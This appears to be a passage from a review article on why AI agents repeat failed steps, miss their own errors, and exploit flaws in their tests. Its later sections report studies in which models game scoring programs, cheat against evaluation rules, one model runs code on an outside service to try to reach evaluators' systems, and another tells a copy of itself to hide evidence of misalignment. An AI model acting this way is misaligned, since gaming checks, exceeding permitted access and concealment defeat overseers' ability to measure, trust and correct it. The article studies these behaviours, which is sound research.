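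So an agent can repeat a failed step without being attached to a goal or plan, and the effects of different remedies support this explanation. Telling the model not to repeat failed calls made almost no difference to the probability of a repeat, while replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. If the model were repeating the call because it valued the plan, rewording the record shouldn't have mattered so much. Deleting the failure from the record was the worst option. It multiplied exact repeats by 2.6, because the model then saw the same text as before and made the same mistake.

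The effect was smaller in the larger models of each family. A line fitted to the six results reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time puts that point between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan argues against relying on it. Copying is therefore a well-supported explanation for very small models but only a possible one for the agents Liu and colleagues tested.

### Whose mistake it appears to be

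Larger models have a different difficulty, in that they can be less likely to point out an error when it appears only in their own reasoning. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) put a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's earlier reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other versions, the same statement also appeared as a user message, a tool output or an entry in the system's memory. Llama 3.3 70B never pointed out arithmetic errors that appeared only in its own reasoning, but it pointed out 86.7% of them when they also appeared in memory. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rate rose from 53.3% to 93.3%.

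An outside label significantly increased explicit corrections in ten of twelve combinations of model and task, each tested on 30 problems. But the relabelled versions also repeated the statement, and in the one case Chen and colleagues examined closely, just setting it apart with brackets or a similar boundary produced part of the increase. The models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the error, so a model that doesn't flag a mistake isn't necessarily still relying on it.

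*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports a similar "blind spot" of 64.5% in 14 models that don't reason at length before answering. The models could correct an error attributed to the user but often missed the same error when it seemed to be their own. Researchers had inserted the errors used for that figure. For mistakes the models made themselves, the test could show only that they knew enough to catch at least 4.3% to 10.8%.

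These results suggest that developers could help agents by editing the mistakes out of their histories. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tried this with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model took over from another agent partway through a task such as filling in a weekly plan, after that agent had entered a wrong value. The researchers measured how many of the next few unfinished entries, usually including the wrong one, were correct at the end:

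| What the history contained | Entries correct |
|---|---|
| The original error | 50% |
| The error and an uninformative note | 51% |
| The error and a note giving the right value | 66% |
| A false record that the agent had entered the right value | 44% |

In the last row, the history shows the right value, but the plan still contains the wrong one. If these models mainly copied what they saw, as Gumaan's small models did, the false record should have helped. Pakhomov and colleagues suggest that a model may use its history to judge what work remains and skip anything that seems finished. This doesn't explain why most of the loss fell on other entries. They also point out that the note arrived as a message from the user, so the effect that Chen and colleagues found might account for some of its advantage.

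A second experiment used everyday applications such as email. After the agent tried to change a database, the researchers varied whether the change had taken effect and whether the receipt reported success. When the change had not taken effect, a false report of success lowered the task completion rate from 45% to 28%. When it had, a report of success raised the rate from 38% to 49%.

Claude Sonnet 5 often repeated a change after a false report of failure. In tasks where the change added a row to the database, it added the row again 51.25% of the time, compared with 3.75% after a true report of success. Trying again was reasonable given the information the agent had, though it would look pointless to someone who saw only the database. An observer therefore needs to know what was in the agent's history before calling a repeated action irrational.

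### Exploiting a test while knowing better

In all of these cases the agent was failing at its task. Reward hacking is closer to a misstated goal, because the agent may be succeeding at something that nobody wanted. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports many examples from OpenAI's o3, which sometimes exploited flaws in the scoring of a programming task instead of solving it. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.)

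METR found this kind of shortcut in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and happened in every run of one of them. On RE-Bench the model could read the whole scoring program, which may have given it the idea and made shortcuts easier. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and they ran in different software, so METR couldn't tell which difference caused the higher rate.

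After o3 had planned one such exploit, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its shortcut was what the user wanted. Telling o3 in advance not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, made almost no difference, and it still planned an exploit in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt described the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences.

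This resembles the genie that understands the wish and doesn't care, but o3 gave its verdict after making the plan and may not have made that judgment while planning. METR also reviewed samples of o3's reasoning provided by OpenAI and confirmed that the model had deliberately planned its exploits. That doesn't establish that o3 had considered the user's wishes and set them aside.

Newer models behave similarly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five of them on tasks that involve breaking into a simulated computer system within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an action as cheating if it is outside the scope of the task or the rules forbid it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts:

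| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These are minimum figures, because AISI's automated monitor may have missed some attempts. When AISI asked the models about their conduct, they called the cheating wrong in less than half of cases. They often said it was allowed, and AISI thinks some of them may have misunderstood the rules.

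In some runs, a model wrote in its reasoning about whether an action would be cheating, then took it anyway. Such reasoning is better evidence of knowing misconduct than an answer the model gives afterwards, but it isn't always available. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 left no reasoning for 87% of its cheating, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases.

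AISI had also set up one task incorrectly, so that no model could solve it. One model kept trying to cheat, and even ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. Unlike the web agent that repeated a click, this model kept changing its methods while apparently pursuing the same result. Its behavior is the closest in these records to that of the relentless agent in the thought experiments, but this is a single case.

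METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The cheating made the model's abilities very hard to measure. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR doesn't consider either number reliable.

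### Frequency, triggers and motives

The tasks, opportunities to cheat and definitions behind o3's 0.7% and GPT-5.4's 14.1% all differ, so the two rates don't show that models have become worse. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling such rates. Comparisons within one test are more useful. On a benchmark that the survey cites, the exploit rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for a version with further reinforcement learning. This suggests that such training can encourage exploits, though the evidence comes from only one family of models.

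The audit in *OWE-Bench* (2026) counts an exploit attempt only if the agent's commands show the purpose of the attempt. It doesn't require stated reasoning, because some models reveal much more of their reasoning than others. This makes the count fairer, but it doesn't settle why a model attempts an exploit, since a command can show that an agent was looking for a hidden answer without showing what the agent ultimately wanted.

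*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 games with deliberate loopholes and found that how often a model cheated in one setting didn't predict how often it cheated in another. This is some evidence against the models having a high score as a stable final goal, since a model with that goal might be expected to exploit any loophole it found. But some loopholes were harder to find than others, so a model with that goal could still have cheated more in some settings than in others.

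Cheating may also be a habit. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) gave models hard programming problems after closing off the easy ways of finding existing solutions. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer instead of working it out, and when simple attempts failed, some tried more elaborate ones. The paper interprets this as a shortcut that models learned in training environments where answers were available, and that they keep using even when it no longer works. METR saw something similar when o3 repeatedly tried to read the answers to a task that didn't provide any.

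However, an agent that wanted a high score would also look for answers, since it couldn't be sure in advance that there were none. It would have more reason to look when a problem was hard, and most of the attempts in *Coding or Cheating?* were on hard problems. Suppose the agent thinks it has a 20% chance of finding the answer. If it could solve an easy problem honestly 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, looking first would raise its chance of success to 92% on the easy problem and 28% on the hard one. The habit and the goal would therefore lead to much the same record.

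An experiment could test whether a model cheats out of habit or as a means to a higher score. If the model had good evidence that cheating couldn't raise its score and still cheated just as often, habit would be the better explanation. If it stopped, that would suggest it had been cheating as a means to a higher score. METR's instructions to o3 changed what the user asked for, but not whether cheating would raise the score. The result is evidence that following the user's wishes wasn't o3's overriding goal, but it doesn't show what goal, if any, o3 had instead.

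Attempts to hide cheating would be stronger evidence that an agent is choosing means to an end, because concealment is useful mainly to an agent that would lose something if it were discovered. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another instance of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment, though training could have produced this behavior as a habit too. Concealment also makes future records harder to interpret. METR says it could become more worried if later models show much less misconduct, because those models may have learned to avoid detection.
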